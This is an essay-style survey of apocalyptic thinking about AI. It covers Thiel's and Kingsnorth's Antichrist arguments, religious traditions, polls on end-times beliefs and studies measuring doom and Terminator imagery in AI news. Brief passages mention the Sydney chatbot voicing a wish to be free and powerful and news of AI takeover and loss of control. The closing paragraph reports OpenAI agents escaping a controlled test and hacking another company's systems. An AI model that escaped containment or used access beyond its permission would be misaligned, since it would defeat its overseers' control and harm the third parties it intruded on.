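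Preachers who expect the prophecies to be fulfilled literally believe the events are still to come, and AI has made some of them easier to picture. A talking image once required a miracle or a hidden speaker, but a chatbot with an animated face can now produce one at very little cost. A ban on buying and selling would have been hard to enforce when people paid in coins, but a bank can now freeze an account in seconds, and software could monitor everyone's purchases at once.

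Believers have applied the same verses to earlier technologies, finding the mark in barcodes, credit cards and implanted chips. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, the psychologist Matthew Billet says that fear of accepting the mark has undermined vaccination against COVID-19. In the 1970s, American Christians passed around a report that a giant computer in Brussels, nicknamed "the Beast", would assign a number to every person on earth. The writer Joe Musser later said that he had invented the computer for a novel and a film about the end times. In this case fiction does seem to have created a fear of a machine, probably because many readers already knew a prophecy that the machine would fulfil.

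### Peter Thiel and the fear of catastrophe

Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for American military and intelligence agencies. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and recordings soon leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes his central claim, that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* repeats his contrast with the seventeenth or eighteenth century, when he said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist like Dr Strangelove.

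The argument is roughly that people who believe a technology could kill everyone will want somebody to stop it everywhere. Only a world government could do that, and a government with the power to stop research everywhere would be the worldwide tyranny of the prophecies. On this view, people who spread the fear are preparing the way for the tyrant, whatever they intend. Thiel called three of them "legionnaires of the Antichrist": the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

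Thiel supports the argument with scripture. He cites a verse in Matthew about wars and rumours of wars as evidence that the Antichrist will rise by talking constantly about Armageddon, the final battle. He also cites Paul's warning that destruction will come just when people are saying "peace and safety". In the third lecture, he described tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance as parts of an "Antichrist-like system", and connected the difficulty of hiding one's wealth from governments with the mark that people need to buy and sell.

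Thiel openly draws much of this argument from fiction. In his essay with Wolfe for First Things, the modern Antichrist is Adrian Veidt, the billionaire villain of Alan Moore's superhero comic *Watchmen* (1986–87). Veidt fakes an alien attack that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the terrified superpowers form a world government. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that the way to gain power is to scare people about the future. They also discuss the Japanese manga *One Piece*, in which a secret dictator has ruled the oceans for eight hundred years and suppressed the technology of an earlier age. *Watchmen* illustrates the argument well but cannot support it, because Moore chose to make the invasion a fraud. The public might at first be unable to tell a warning about a real danger from a fraudulent one.

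The worry about world government also has a secular history. After the Second World War, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, agreed with those who thought permanent peace was impossible without world government. But governments went on to limit nuclear weapons by treaty while remaining separate states. There are many ways to limit a dangerous technology without handing the planet to one ruler, such as a national law that makes companies test their products. According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), Thiel argued that people who propose limits on technology risk bringing about the destruction of the United States and totalitarian rule over the world. He would need to show why these more limited measures would lead to those outcomes.

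Thiel's signs of the Antichrist also fit too many people. Anyone who warns of a catastrophe and proposes a way to avoid it is talking about Armageddon and promising safety, even if the catastrophe is real. The signs nearly fit Thiel himself, who has warned audiences in four cities about a coming tyranny. Christians have long named candidates for the Antichrist, and a list by the Catholic ministry Word on Fire includes Nero, Martin Luther, Napoleon, Hitler, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Thiel can partly answer this, because in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* he treats Nero and Napoleon as "types", forerunners who resemble the Antichrist without being him. This makes his claim easier to defend, but it also means that no failed candidate could count against it.

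Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* (Winfield, 2026) reported that Catholic institutions hurried to deny involvement. The Angelicum, the Dominican university where Pope Leo XIV wrote his doctoral thesis, said the event would not take place there. The Catholic University of America said it was not sponsoring or hosting the lectures, although an announcement named an institute at the university as joint organiser. Balmer reported for Reuters that the talks began on 15 March and ran for four days, by invitation only and without the press.

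The secrecy around Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures in Rome did not last, and Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous" (Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*). The Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro objected to the way Thiel had moved from money to sacred texts and appeared as an interpreter of the Apocalypse, which the full title of Spadaro's *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026) calls "the Apocalypse as strategy". *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), a commentary from the conservative Christian outlet The Washington Stand, declines to side with the protesters outside, though its author thinks Thiel is wrong about some things.

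*The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Thiel and Wolfe published in First Things after the Rome lectures, mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that frighten young people, alongside climate change, falling populations and nuclear weapons. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times but was too cautious to say so until after he had resigned. They suggest that he suspected Hans Küng, a liberal Swiss theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic, of being the Antichrist.

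Thiel focused on AI again in Nashville that autumn. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo of using the unpopularity of AI to make themselves popular. Critics have noticed that his Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. The columnist Ross Douthat had already suggested to him that Palantir's surveillance technology might be useful to the Antichrist. A financial motive would not make Thiel's argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely the weak step from regulation to world government. Restraint has also become harder to portray as a cause for people who hate science. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Tesla backed him.

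### Paul Kingsnorth and the Machine

Thiel associates the Antichrist with those who would restrain technology, while the English novelist and essayist Paul Kingsnorth associates it with the technology itself. In his 2023 essay *Rage Against the Machine*, Kingsnorth asks what force lies behind the screens and wires of the internet, and tells readers to expect a supernatural answer.

Kingsnorth begins with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a journalist it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. The transcript suggests to him a being struggling to be born, and he connects this with a fear at least as old as *Frankenstein*. But language models are trained on human writing, including many stories about trapped machines that long for freedom, so one could produce Sydney's lines without any being behind them.

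Kingsnorth's next piece of evidence is the verb "usher". The columnist Ezra Klein had asked AI developers why they were building something that they thought might end in calamity. Klein wrote that many of them feel a responsibility to "usher this new form of intelligence into the world". Kingsnorth notes that to usher means to guide someone somewhere, and asks who that someone could be. But the verb is Klein's, from his summary of several conversations. Later in the essay, Kingsnorth quotes the phrase as the developers' own feeling, with "consciousness" in place of "intelligence". His argument depends on that change, because ordinary software could be intelligent without being anyone.

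Kingsnorth then turns to Rudolf Steiner, the founder of the spiritual movement anthroposophy. Steiner taught in 1919 that Ahriman, a cold and calculating spirit associated with technology, would one day appear in physical form. In 1986 the computer scientist David Black proposed that computers would be Ahriman's body. Kingsnorth does not accept Steiner's theology but keeps the image of a spirit embodied in machines. He describes the internet as a nervous system and says people build its mind by putting their thoughts into it all day.

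Sayers (2025), in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, pressed Kingsnorth on whether he meant this literally. Kingsnorth replied that as a Christian he believes in external forces of evil. He also called his view an intuition that he was not trying to prove, and remarked that it is very easy to predict the rise of the Antichrist every five minutes. He stood by the statement in his book *Against the Machine* (2025) that the machines are a body whose mind is developing, but he did not know whether that mind was the Antichrist, something demonic or something that humans could make. He thought the next five years would show whether AI was a bubble or was taking us into uncharted territory. Events could settle that question but not the religious one, since AI could become enormously powerful without being a body for the Antichrist or anything demonic.

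Kingsnorth's Antichrist also differs from Thiel's in being a system rather than a person. Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*, a review of the book, explains that he calls this system the Machine and that it includes progress, modernity and the growth of technology. Believers cannot vote a system out of office, so he recommends *ascesis*, the Christian practice of self-denial, which can extend to smashing one's phone with a hammer. He has given up smartphones and satellite navigation, refuses to scan QR codes and turns his computer off at weekends.

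Thiel and Kingsnorth also disagree about Luddites and Yudkowsky. Thiel's Antichrist is a Luddite, while Kingsnorth says he is very happy to call himself a Luddite. Yudkowsky, whom Thiel counts among the Antichrist's soldiers, has argued that states should be willing to destroy data centres that break an international ban on advanced AI. Kingsnorth thinks Yudkowsky is a mad eccentric, but he told Sayers that bombing data centres would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, though he expected someone to build new ones. A person who expects the Antichrist may therefore fear either AI or the people who want to restrain it.

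### Catholic, Muslim and Jewish readings

Official Catholic teaching on AI has been much less apocalyptic than the lectures in Rome. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, refers to the speaking image of Revelation 13 to warn people against worshipping something they have made, but it does not say that the prophecy is coming true. It says that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Old Testament, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak or at least seems to.

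Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May 2026. In it, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, the pope warns that without ethical oversight AI could deepen inequality, weaken human relationships and concentrate power. Governments and companies can act on these problems, and the pope asks them to. In *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, Schneider argues that a central theme of the encyclical is its opposition to the secular apocalypses that have spread in AI culture.

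Islamic tradition has its own great deceiver, the Dajjal, or false messiah. Hadith, the reports of Muhammad's words and deeds, describe him as blind in one eye and able to command the rain. In one hadith, he offers to raise a man's dead parents, and devils appear in their likeness. Another says that before the last hour a man's whip and the strap of his sandal will speak to him. Readers can easily connect the devils with chatbots that imitate the dead, and the talking whip and strap with smartphones, and popular preachers online make such connections. Traditional scholars grade a hadith by the reliability of the people who passed it on, so its resemblance to a new device does not raise its grade.

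Jewish discussions of artificial beings have drawn more on the golem than on the end of days. In the Talmud, the scholar Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. Rabbi Zeira recognises the man as artificial because he cannot speak, whereas the image in Revelation deceives people by speaking. Around 1700, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi considered whether a golem could count towards the ten men required for communal prayer, which was a question about what an artificial person is rather than about catastrophe.

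Newspapers also attribute prophecies about AI to famous seers, especially Baba Vanga, a blind Bulgarian mystic who died in 1996. She left no writings, and the articles typically cite no dated record from her lifetime. Without one, nobody can tell an old prediction from a recent invention. The articles are therefore not evidence that anyone foresaw AI, though they may show that editors expect readers to enjoy prophecies about it.

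### Forecasts that resemble an apocalypse

Writers with no interest in scripture may tell a similar story. Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, made the best-known case for this in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books by AI futurists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

Geraci traces the ancient apocalypses to people who felt alienated from a world in which good was losing to evil. They expected God to end that world soon and replace it with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in new and incorruptible bodies. In the futurists' books, the evils are ignorance, ageing and death, and the outcome is guaranteed by evolution and the steady growth of computing power instead of by God. The perfect world is one of machine intelligence and virtual reality, which people enter by copying their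 minds into computers. Geraci also argued that the promise of such a future helps win prestige and funding for research in robotics and AI.

The comparison is strongest for writers like Kurzweil, who, when asked whether God exists, replied, "I would say, 'Not yet.'" But Geraci chose authors who had written visionary books, so his material cannot show how common the pattern is among people who work on AI. The comparison also explains hope better than fear. Revelation ends with a new heaven and a new earth for the faithful, but in warnings like Yudkowsky's everybody dies, including those who predicted it. Such warnings leave out the salvation that ancient readers found comforting.

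Beth Singler, a British anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studied how people live with such expectations. She did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits) and groups interested in superhuman AI. In a 2019 article in the journal *Zygon*, she contrasted the optimism at a transhumanist event with the distress some people reported over Roko's basilisk. This is a thought experiment from an internet forum in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist but did not help create it. The argument closely resembles a sermon about hell, and it frightened some readers who had no religious belief.

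Singler also collected social media posts in which people described themselves as "blessed by the algorithm", for instance because a platform had shown their work to more viewers. Like jokes about Skynet, such phrases have to be interpreted carefully. A musician who thanks the algorithm may imagine a power that watches and judges, or may only be making fun of a company whose decisions nobody can predict. Researchers can distinguish the two through fieldwork, but they cannot determine how common each is, because the people in online forums and at transhumanist events have chosen to be there.

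The resemblance between AI forecasts and religious prophecy does not refute the forecasts, though critics sometimes treat it as if it did. A geologist who warns a town that its volcano will soon erupt also predicts the end of the world the townspeople know, calls on them to change their lives at once, and promises safety to those who listen. Her warning has most of the structure of an apocalyptic prophecy, but she bases it on earthquakes and gas readings, and will withdraw it if the readings return to normal. The townspeople have to check her measurements to find out whether she is right, because calling her a prophet, in admiration or in scorn, does not affect whether the volcano erupts.

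A forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy can still be a useful reason for suspicion. A forecaster who finds the story satisfying in itself is likely to make particular mistakes, such as being too certain or choosing a date that falls conveniently within their own lifetime. Checking for these mistakes gives readers evidence about the forecast itself, beyond its resemblance to prophecy.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) proposes looking at how people behave as well as what they tell pollsters. In May 2012 the polling firm Ipsos found that one in seven people worldwide believed the end was near, and 8% named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have made farewell visits or taken out large loans they would never have to repay. The essay concludes that they did not really believe it, and contrasts them with climate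 scientists, who work hard to gather evidence for the catastrophe they predict. That conclusion may be a little hasty, since people who sincerely believe that smoking will kill them also go on smoking. But the gap between answers and behaviour is a good reason not to take every answer in a poll about the end of the world at face value.

### How many people expect the end, and what difference it makes

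Pew Research Center (2022) reported that 39% of American adults believed humanity was "living in the end times". Pew asked the question in April 2022, more than half a year before the release of ChatGPT, so today's chatbots cannot explain the figure. Agreement does not always mean expecting the end soon, because some Christians believe the end times began with the resurrection of Jesus.

In a more detailed study, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026) examined whether it matters what kind of end a person expects. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a theory to fit the results. The participants were Catholics,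 mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people without a religion.

Nearly one in three participants agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take this to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, a transformation that leads to utopia, or a comet destroying the planet. The figure therefore does not measure the share of Americans who expect everybody to die. It is also an uncertain guide to the whole population, because the researchers recruited people from six religious groups, including Jews and Muslims, who are small minorities in the United States.

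The questionnaire measured five dimensions of end-of-world beliefs, covering when people think the end will come, what will cause it, whether anyone can influence it and whether it is welcome. Each participant then read about one randomly assigned type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending a huge part of the national budget or imposing martial law. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) and UC Irvine describe the following pattern.

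| Dimension | Question behind it | People who scored high on it |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | Saw risks as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Human causes | Will people bring it about? | Saw risks as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Divine causes | Will God or another supernatural force bring it about? | Supported extreme action less |
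| Personal control | Can I influence what happens? | Were more willing to accept drastic government intervention |
| Emotional valence | Will the end be a good thing? | Tolerated more risk but also supported extreme action more |

Participants who expected the world to end soon wanted more action, although people sometimes assume that such believers stop caring about the future. Participants who believed in divine causes tended to want less action. The two beliefs often occur together, so an evangelical who thinks that God will end the world within twenty years has one belief associated with supporting drastic measures and another associated with opposing them. People can also believe in both human and divine causes. Participants of every religious background tended to agree that people play a part in the fate of the species, even in groups where belief in a divine cause was strong, such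 as evangelicals and Muslims.

Evangelicals and Muslims were also more likely to see the end as a step towards something better. Kingsnorth took the same view, telling Sayers that the coming of the Antichrist is all good for a Christian because everything gets sorted out afterwards. The researchers were puzzled that people who welcome the end support extreme measures against global risks. One possible explanation is that people who look forward to a great upheaval do not mind measures such as martial law, whatever the government's reason for imposing them.

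Religion is not the only influence on these beliefs. They generally weakened with age, except among evangelicals and Muslims. According to a passage of the paper quoted in IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, political orientation and socioeconomic status each explained less than 6% of the variation. Ethnicity and gender each explained less than 2%. The main question is how strongly end-of-world beliefs predict people's responses to risks, but the two universities' public summaries give only the direction of each association, not its size. The difference between believers and others could therefore be large or barely noticeable.

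The direction of causation is also uncertain. Billet and his colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, and the associations remained. But they surveyed people only once, and someone already terrified of nuclear war or AI may conclude from that fear that the end is near. Two of the findings are also nearly true by definition, since someone who expects humans to destroy the world soon can hardly consider nuclear war a minor risk. The finding on divine causes is more informative, because a believer could easily have held that God expects people to resist.

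The study provides less evidence about AI than much of the coverage suggests. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime tend to see risks "like climate change, pandemics or AI" as more severe. However, the published summaries report the five types of risk together and give no separate result for technology. The technological category also combined AI with disinformation, which frightens people for different reasons. If the random assignment was even, only about 280 of the 1,409 participants answered questions about technological risks. An equal split across the six religious groups would leave fewer than fifty people in each, too few to tell with any precision whether Muslims or evangelicals who expect God to end the world are more or less worried about AI than other people.

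## How often news reports use science fiction and doom

People who work on AI have long complained that journalists illustrate their work with the Terminator. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the Future of Life Institute, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began campaigning on the dangers of AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in December 2023 that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo", according to Reason. He conceded that the greatest science fiction he had read or watched was about AIs going rogue.

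When Elon Musk and more than a hundred other technology executives published an open letter about autonomous weapons in August 2017, EUobserver's *'Killer robots' are not about Terminator* remarked that photo editors must have enjoyed illustrating the story. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) describes pictures of white or metallic humanoids that hold weapons, press nuclear buttons or march like soldiers with angry faces. Pictures of humanoids with red eyes often come from stock image databases, and the phrase "killer robots" seems to encourage editors to use them.

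Javorsky and Altman were talking about coverage of their own organisations, but others complain about news coverage of AI in general. Nielsen reviewed the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, written for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. He had heard several people in the technology industry describe the coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. Researchers can test that claim by counting articles.

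### The "Terminator Syndrome"

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the belief that negative news coverage, and especially its alleged use of imagery from *The Terminator*, is to blame for public concern about AI. They called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome", partly as a pun, because they thought the belief could terminate public discussion of AI before it begins if nobody checks it.

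Researchers tested the claim that coverage of AI was negative by running news text from 1956 to 2018 through a Google tool that estimates from a text's wording whether its tone is positive or negative. The results did not support the claim.

Garvey and Maskal were writing about digital health, where they thought public debate could still influence how the technology developed. They feared that scientists and developers who expected hostile coverage would not engage properly with journalists or the public. This resembles Kitzinger's "sci-fi alibi", in which a belief about fiction also lets scientists avoid an argument with laypeople. Such avoidance could make coverage worse, because a journalist who cannot reach a researcher may settle for a company's press office. The warning is plausible, but the study does not establish it, because tone scores for newspaper text cannot show whether scientists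 turned down interviews.

The test also fits the complaint imperfectly, because the complaint was largely about pictures and the tool analysed words. An article that praises a robot surgeon beneath a photograph of a metal skull could score as positive. The tool might also score a hopeful article about software that detects tumours as negative because it mentions cancer and death. The period studied affects the fit too, since it includes 28 years before *The Terminator* came out and ends four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

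### Mostly favourable coverage

Other researchers have reached similar results by different methods. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied thirty years of the *New York Times* and found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education had grown, but so had worries about ethics, jobs and loss of control.

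Obozintsev (2018) notes in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, that fears of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. A rare worry can triple and remain rare, so the increase alone does not show that a newspaper has turned against AI. For example, if one article in a hundred mentions loss of control and the share triples, 97 in a hundred still do not mention it.

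Obozintsev's own study is small but unusually useful here because she counted references to fictional machines. She searched for stories from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening, and took a random tenth of the results. This gave her 58 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *USA Today*, and six segments from CNN. She recorded the storyline or storylines each one used.

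The hopeful social progress frame appeared in 43 of the 64 stories (67%, although the thesis gives 57%), and the opposing Pandora's box frame appeared in 21 (33%). Twenty stories treated AI as a race between companies or countries.

Nine stories, or 14%, referred to a fictional AI, with four mentions of *The Terminator* and three of HAL. *The Terminator* usually came up in articles about autonomous weapons, for instance when the *New York Times* reported that people in the military called the question of how much independence to give such weapons "the Terminator conundrum". HAL came up in articles about machines that sound or think like people. Five of the nine stories used the Pandora's box frame. About 24% of all stories with that frame mentioned a fictional AI, compared with 9% of the rest. One of the four without it was a cheerful *Washington Post* article about software that recommends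 films.

These figures are rough. With only 64 stories, the true share that mention a fictional AI could easily be anywhere from 8% to 25%. A second coder who checked a fifth of the stories agreed with Obozintsev more than 80% of the time on which ones used the Pandora's box frame, but a statistical check suggested that much of this agreement could have been chance. Her search would also have missed articles about killer robots that didn't use the words "artificial intelligence" near the top. Even so, with only four mentions of the Terminator in 64 stories, the error would have to be enormous for it to appear in every article.

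The research that Nielsen reviewed reached similar conclusions. A 2018 study of British news, led by J. Scott Brennen at the Reuters Institute, found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that news organisations covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and her colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen acknowledged that some articles carry a still from a Terminator film, but his main criticism was that journalists too often accept the industry's claims without questioning them.

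Most of those studies predate the boom in generative AI, which produces text and images. Early research on British headlines about generative AI found that they alternated between promises that it would solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

### Fear in the headlines

Researchers at Rutgers University reached a much darker conclusion from a much larger collection. Their preprint, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), analyses nearly 70,000 headlines that Google News carried between November 2020 and February 2024, and concludes that they contain an unreasonable amount of negativity and frightening language. In the journal version, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) blame such language for a public "AI phobia" that makes people resist the technology.

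For the preprint, human annotators read a random 12,000 of the headlines and judged 1,284 of them, or 10.7%, to be fear-inducing. They counted any headline that evoked fear, worry, anxiety or concern. One such headline said that OpenAI aimed to create AI as smart as humans with funds from Microsoft. The annotators included it because it raised social and ethical concerns, though an investor might have read it as good news. Headlines about extinction or robot armies can therefore be only part of the 10.7%.

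The researchers also ran several sentiment tools on the whole collection. One rated 60% of the headlines positive and 40% negative, but it had no neutral category, so it had to label even routine product announcements as one or the other. Two others gave a mildly positive average, and a fourth gave a very slightly negative one. Most of these results would support Garvey and Maskal's conclusion.

The preprint nevertheless calls the 10.7% "extremely significant" and compares frightening headlines to a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice, which is enough to kill. We know this about cyanide because people have studied its effect on the body. The comparison takes for granted that a small share of frightening headlines is also harmful, but counting headlines does not show how they affect readers.

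The team also trained programs to recognise fear-inducing headlines, but counting the headlines they flag could overstate how common such headlines are. The most accurate program was right 83% of the time in a test where half the headlines were fear-inducing. It caught 311 of 385 such headlines and wrongly flagged 71 of 386 others. Among 1,000 ordinary headlines, about 107 would be fear-inducing by the annotators' standard. With the same error rates, the program would correctly flag about 86 of those and wrongly flag about 164 others. The count would then put fear-inducing headlines at 25%, more than twice the annotators' figure.

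### How often the news mentions extinction

A negative article about AI may concern biased hiring software or a fake video of a politician, so researchers have to separate the risks to find out how much of the news is about doom. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise every harm mentioned in each of 42,853 English-language articles and sort the harms into categories. The articles came from 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024.

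The model found harms in 16,312 of the articles. About half of these (50.6%) reported societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third (32.9%) reported legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, in a category that covered human extinction, AI that acts against human interests, and loss of control leading to war or the use of nuclear weapons. That is about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of the whole collection, which also includes articles that mentioned no harm.

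The model made mistakes, but probably not enough to change the overall finding. The researchers kept only categories in which it had found at least 70% of the harms that human coders had identified in a test sample. If it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and wrongly flagged none, such articles would actually make up about 10% of those that reported harms and 4% of the whole collection. A bigger uncertainty is that the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. Newspapers that charge their readers may cover extinction more or less often than free ones.

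Existential risk appeared somewhat more often in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%). It appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and least often in Africa.

The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used a different list of risks and found harms in 12,385 articles from the same period. For each of four risks, the table gives the share of those articles in each country that reported it. An article could report more than one risk.

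| Risk | South Africa | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 44.6% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% |
| Malicious use | 32.5% | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.2% | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% |
| Misinformation | 18.9% | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% |

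Extinction has no separate row because the researchers counted it under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category was most common in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). It also includes software that works badly, so fewer than a fifth of American articles about AI's harms predict human extinction. Within this category, left-wing American outlets wrote mostly about such failures, for example chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation.

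So an American reader's chance of seeing a takeover story in the news depends partly on which outlet they read. But throughout the table, reports of people misusing AI, or of its effects on jobs, inequality and the environment, are far more common than extinction was in the 27-country count. The two studies use the same news database and period, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their data end in October 2024, so they don't cover any changes in the news since then, for instance after leading AI companies began to call for a slowdown in 2026.

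In a London School of Economics dissertation, Horváthová (2025) examined how British news reports on existential risk draw on science fiction. She used discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts present their subject, which can show how journalists use science fiction but is less suited to measuring how often they do.

### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same numbers. If one headline in ten is worrying, Garvey and Maskal's readers may be relieved, while the Rutgers team may be alarmed. But the studies also measured different things.

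Headlines have to attract attention, while articles have room to qualify them. The Rutgers preprint cites research finding that when an article quotes a prominent person saying AI threatens humanity, the journalist almost always goes on to reject the claim. Someone who counted only headlines would find more alarm in such articles than someone who read to the end. But reading whole articles can also turn up more fear, because a long article has space for one worried paragraph among twenty hopeful ones. Obozintsev marked a frame as present wherever it appeared, which may be why she found the Pandora's box frame in a third of her stories, while the Rutgers annotators found fear, very broadly defined, in only a tenth of their headlines. The choice of sources also affects how much fear a study finds. The Rutgers collection included press releases and the blogs of Microsoft and Nvidia, which are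 unlikely to warn readers about their own products, whereas Allaham and his colleagues filtered out company blogs.

Bunz and Braghieri (2022), in *The AI doctor will see you now*, collected 365 articles about AI in medicine, published between 1980 and 2019 in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Guardian*. They found that the coverage tended to present AI as outperforming doctors. In a 1990s headline, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a computer "brain" had outperformed doctors in diagnosing heart attacks. The experiment involved 331 patients at a San Diego hospital, and the scientific paper behind the story said more cautiously that the program might be "a valuable aid". Bunz and Braghieri did not try to represent the news as a whole, and they closely analysed only eleven articles from before 2015.

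A sentiment tool would probably rate the heart-attack story as positive, since accurate diagnosis is good for patients. But readers also learn from it that a machine has surpassed human experts. Someone who fears being surpassed could find that more unsettling than a photograph of a robot with a gun. Favourable coverage can therefore increase the fear of being surpassed without increasing the fear that machines will kill people.

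The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the amount and tone of coverage. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Málaga, compares headlines in ten European and American newspapers from the six months before and after the release. The number of headlines rose from 273 to 1,409. Positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%. The reassuring results of studies that ended in 2016 or 2018 cover only the period before this change.

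The Málaga researchers also built an index of "AI anxiety", the feeling that AI is alien, opaque and independent of humans. It combines features such as human-like descriptions of AI, talk of an uncertain future and clickbait techniques. The index rose by 11% overall. It rose by 61% in regional papers such as the *Manchester Evening News* but fell by 7% in national ones such as the *Guardian*. Someone who studied only national papers would have concluded that ChatGPT made headlines slightly less anxious.

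These counts cover words, so they don't settle the complaint about pictures. AIhub describes the pictures of military AI without counting them, and Javorsky and Altman were speaking from memory. Their memories and the counts could both be accurate, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose that a newspaper publishes 210 articles about AI in a year, most of them favourable. Of these, 200 carry ordinary pictures of offices, executives and circuit boards, and the other ten, about 5%, show a Terminator. Marta, the bookkeeper, reads them all. By December she remembers one in forty of the ordinary pictures and half of the Terminators, which is five of each. Half of the pictures she remembers are now Terminators, so she would honestly say that the newspaper uses them all the time.

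A campaigner who warns about AI would have an even stronger impression. Suppose that only twelve of the 210 articles are about AI risk, and that these include eight of the ten articles with a Terminator picture. Two thirds of the articles on the campaigner's subject would then have the picture, so the impression wouldn't depend on remembering those articles better than others. A researcher who measured the tone of all 210 articles would still find that the newspaper was friendly to AI.

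The example depends on Marta remembering a Terminator twenty times as easily as an office, and real readers may not. In an older survey that Obozintsev cites, Dodd and colleagues asked laypeople to describe a story about AI they had recently come across in the media. Only 6% recalled a negative portrayal, compared with about 44% who recalled a positive one and 50% a neutral one. If frightening coverage dominated people's memories, more of them should have recalled a negative portrayal. But the question was about stories, and a reader can forget what an article said and still remember the picture of red eyes above it.

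## Surveys of fear and of film viewing

Americans heard a lot of alarming news about AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI said that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. A researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

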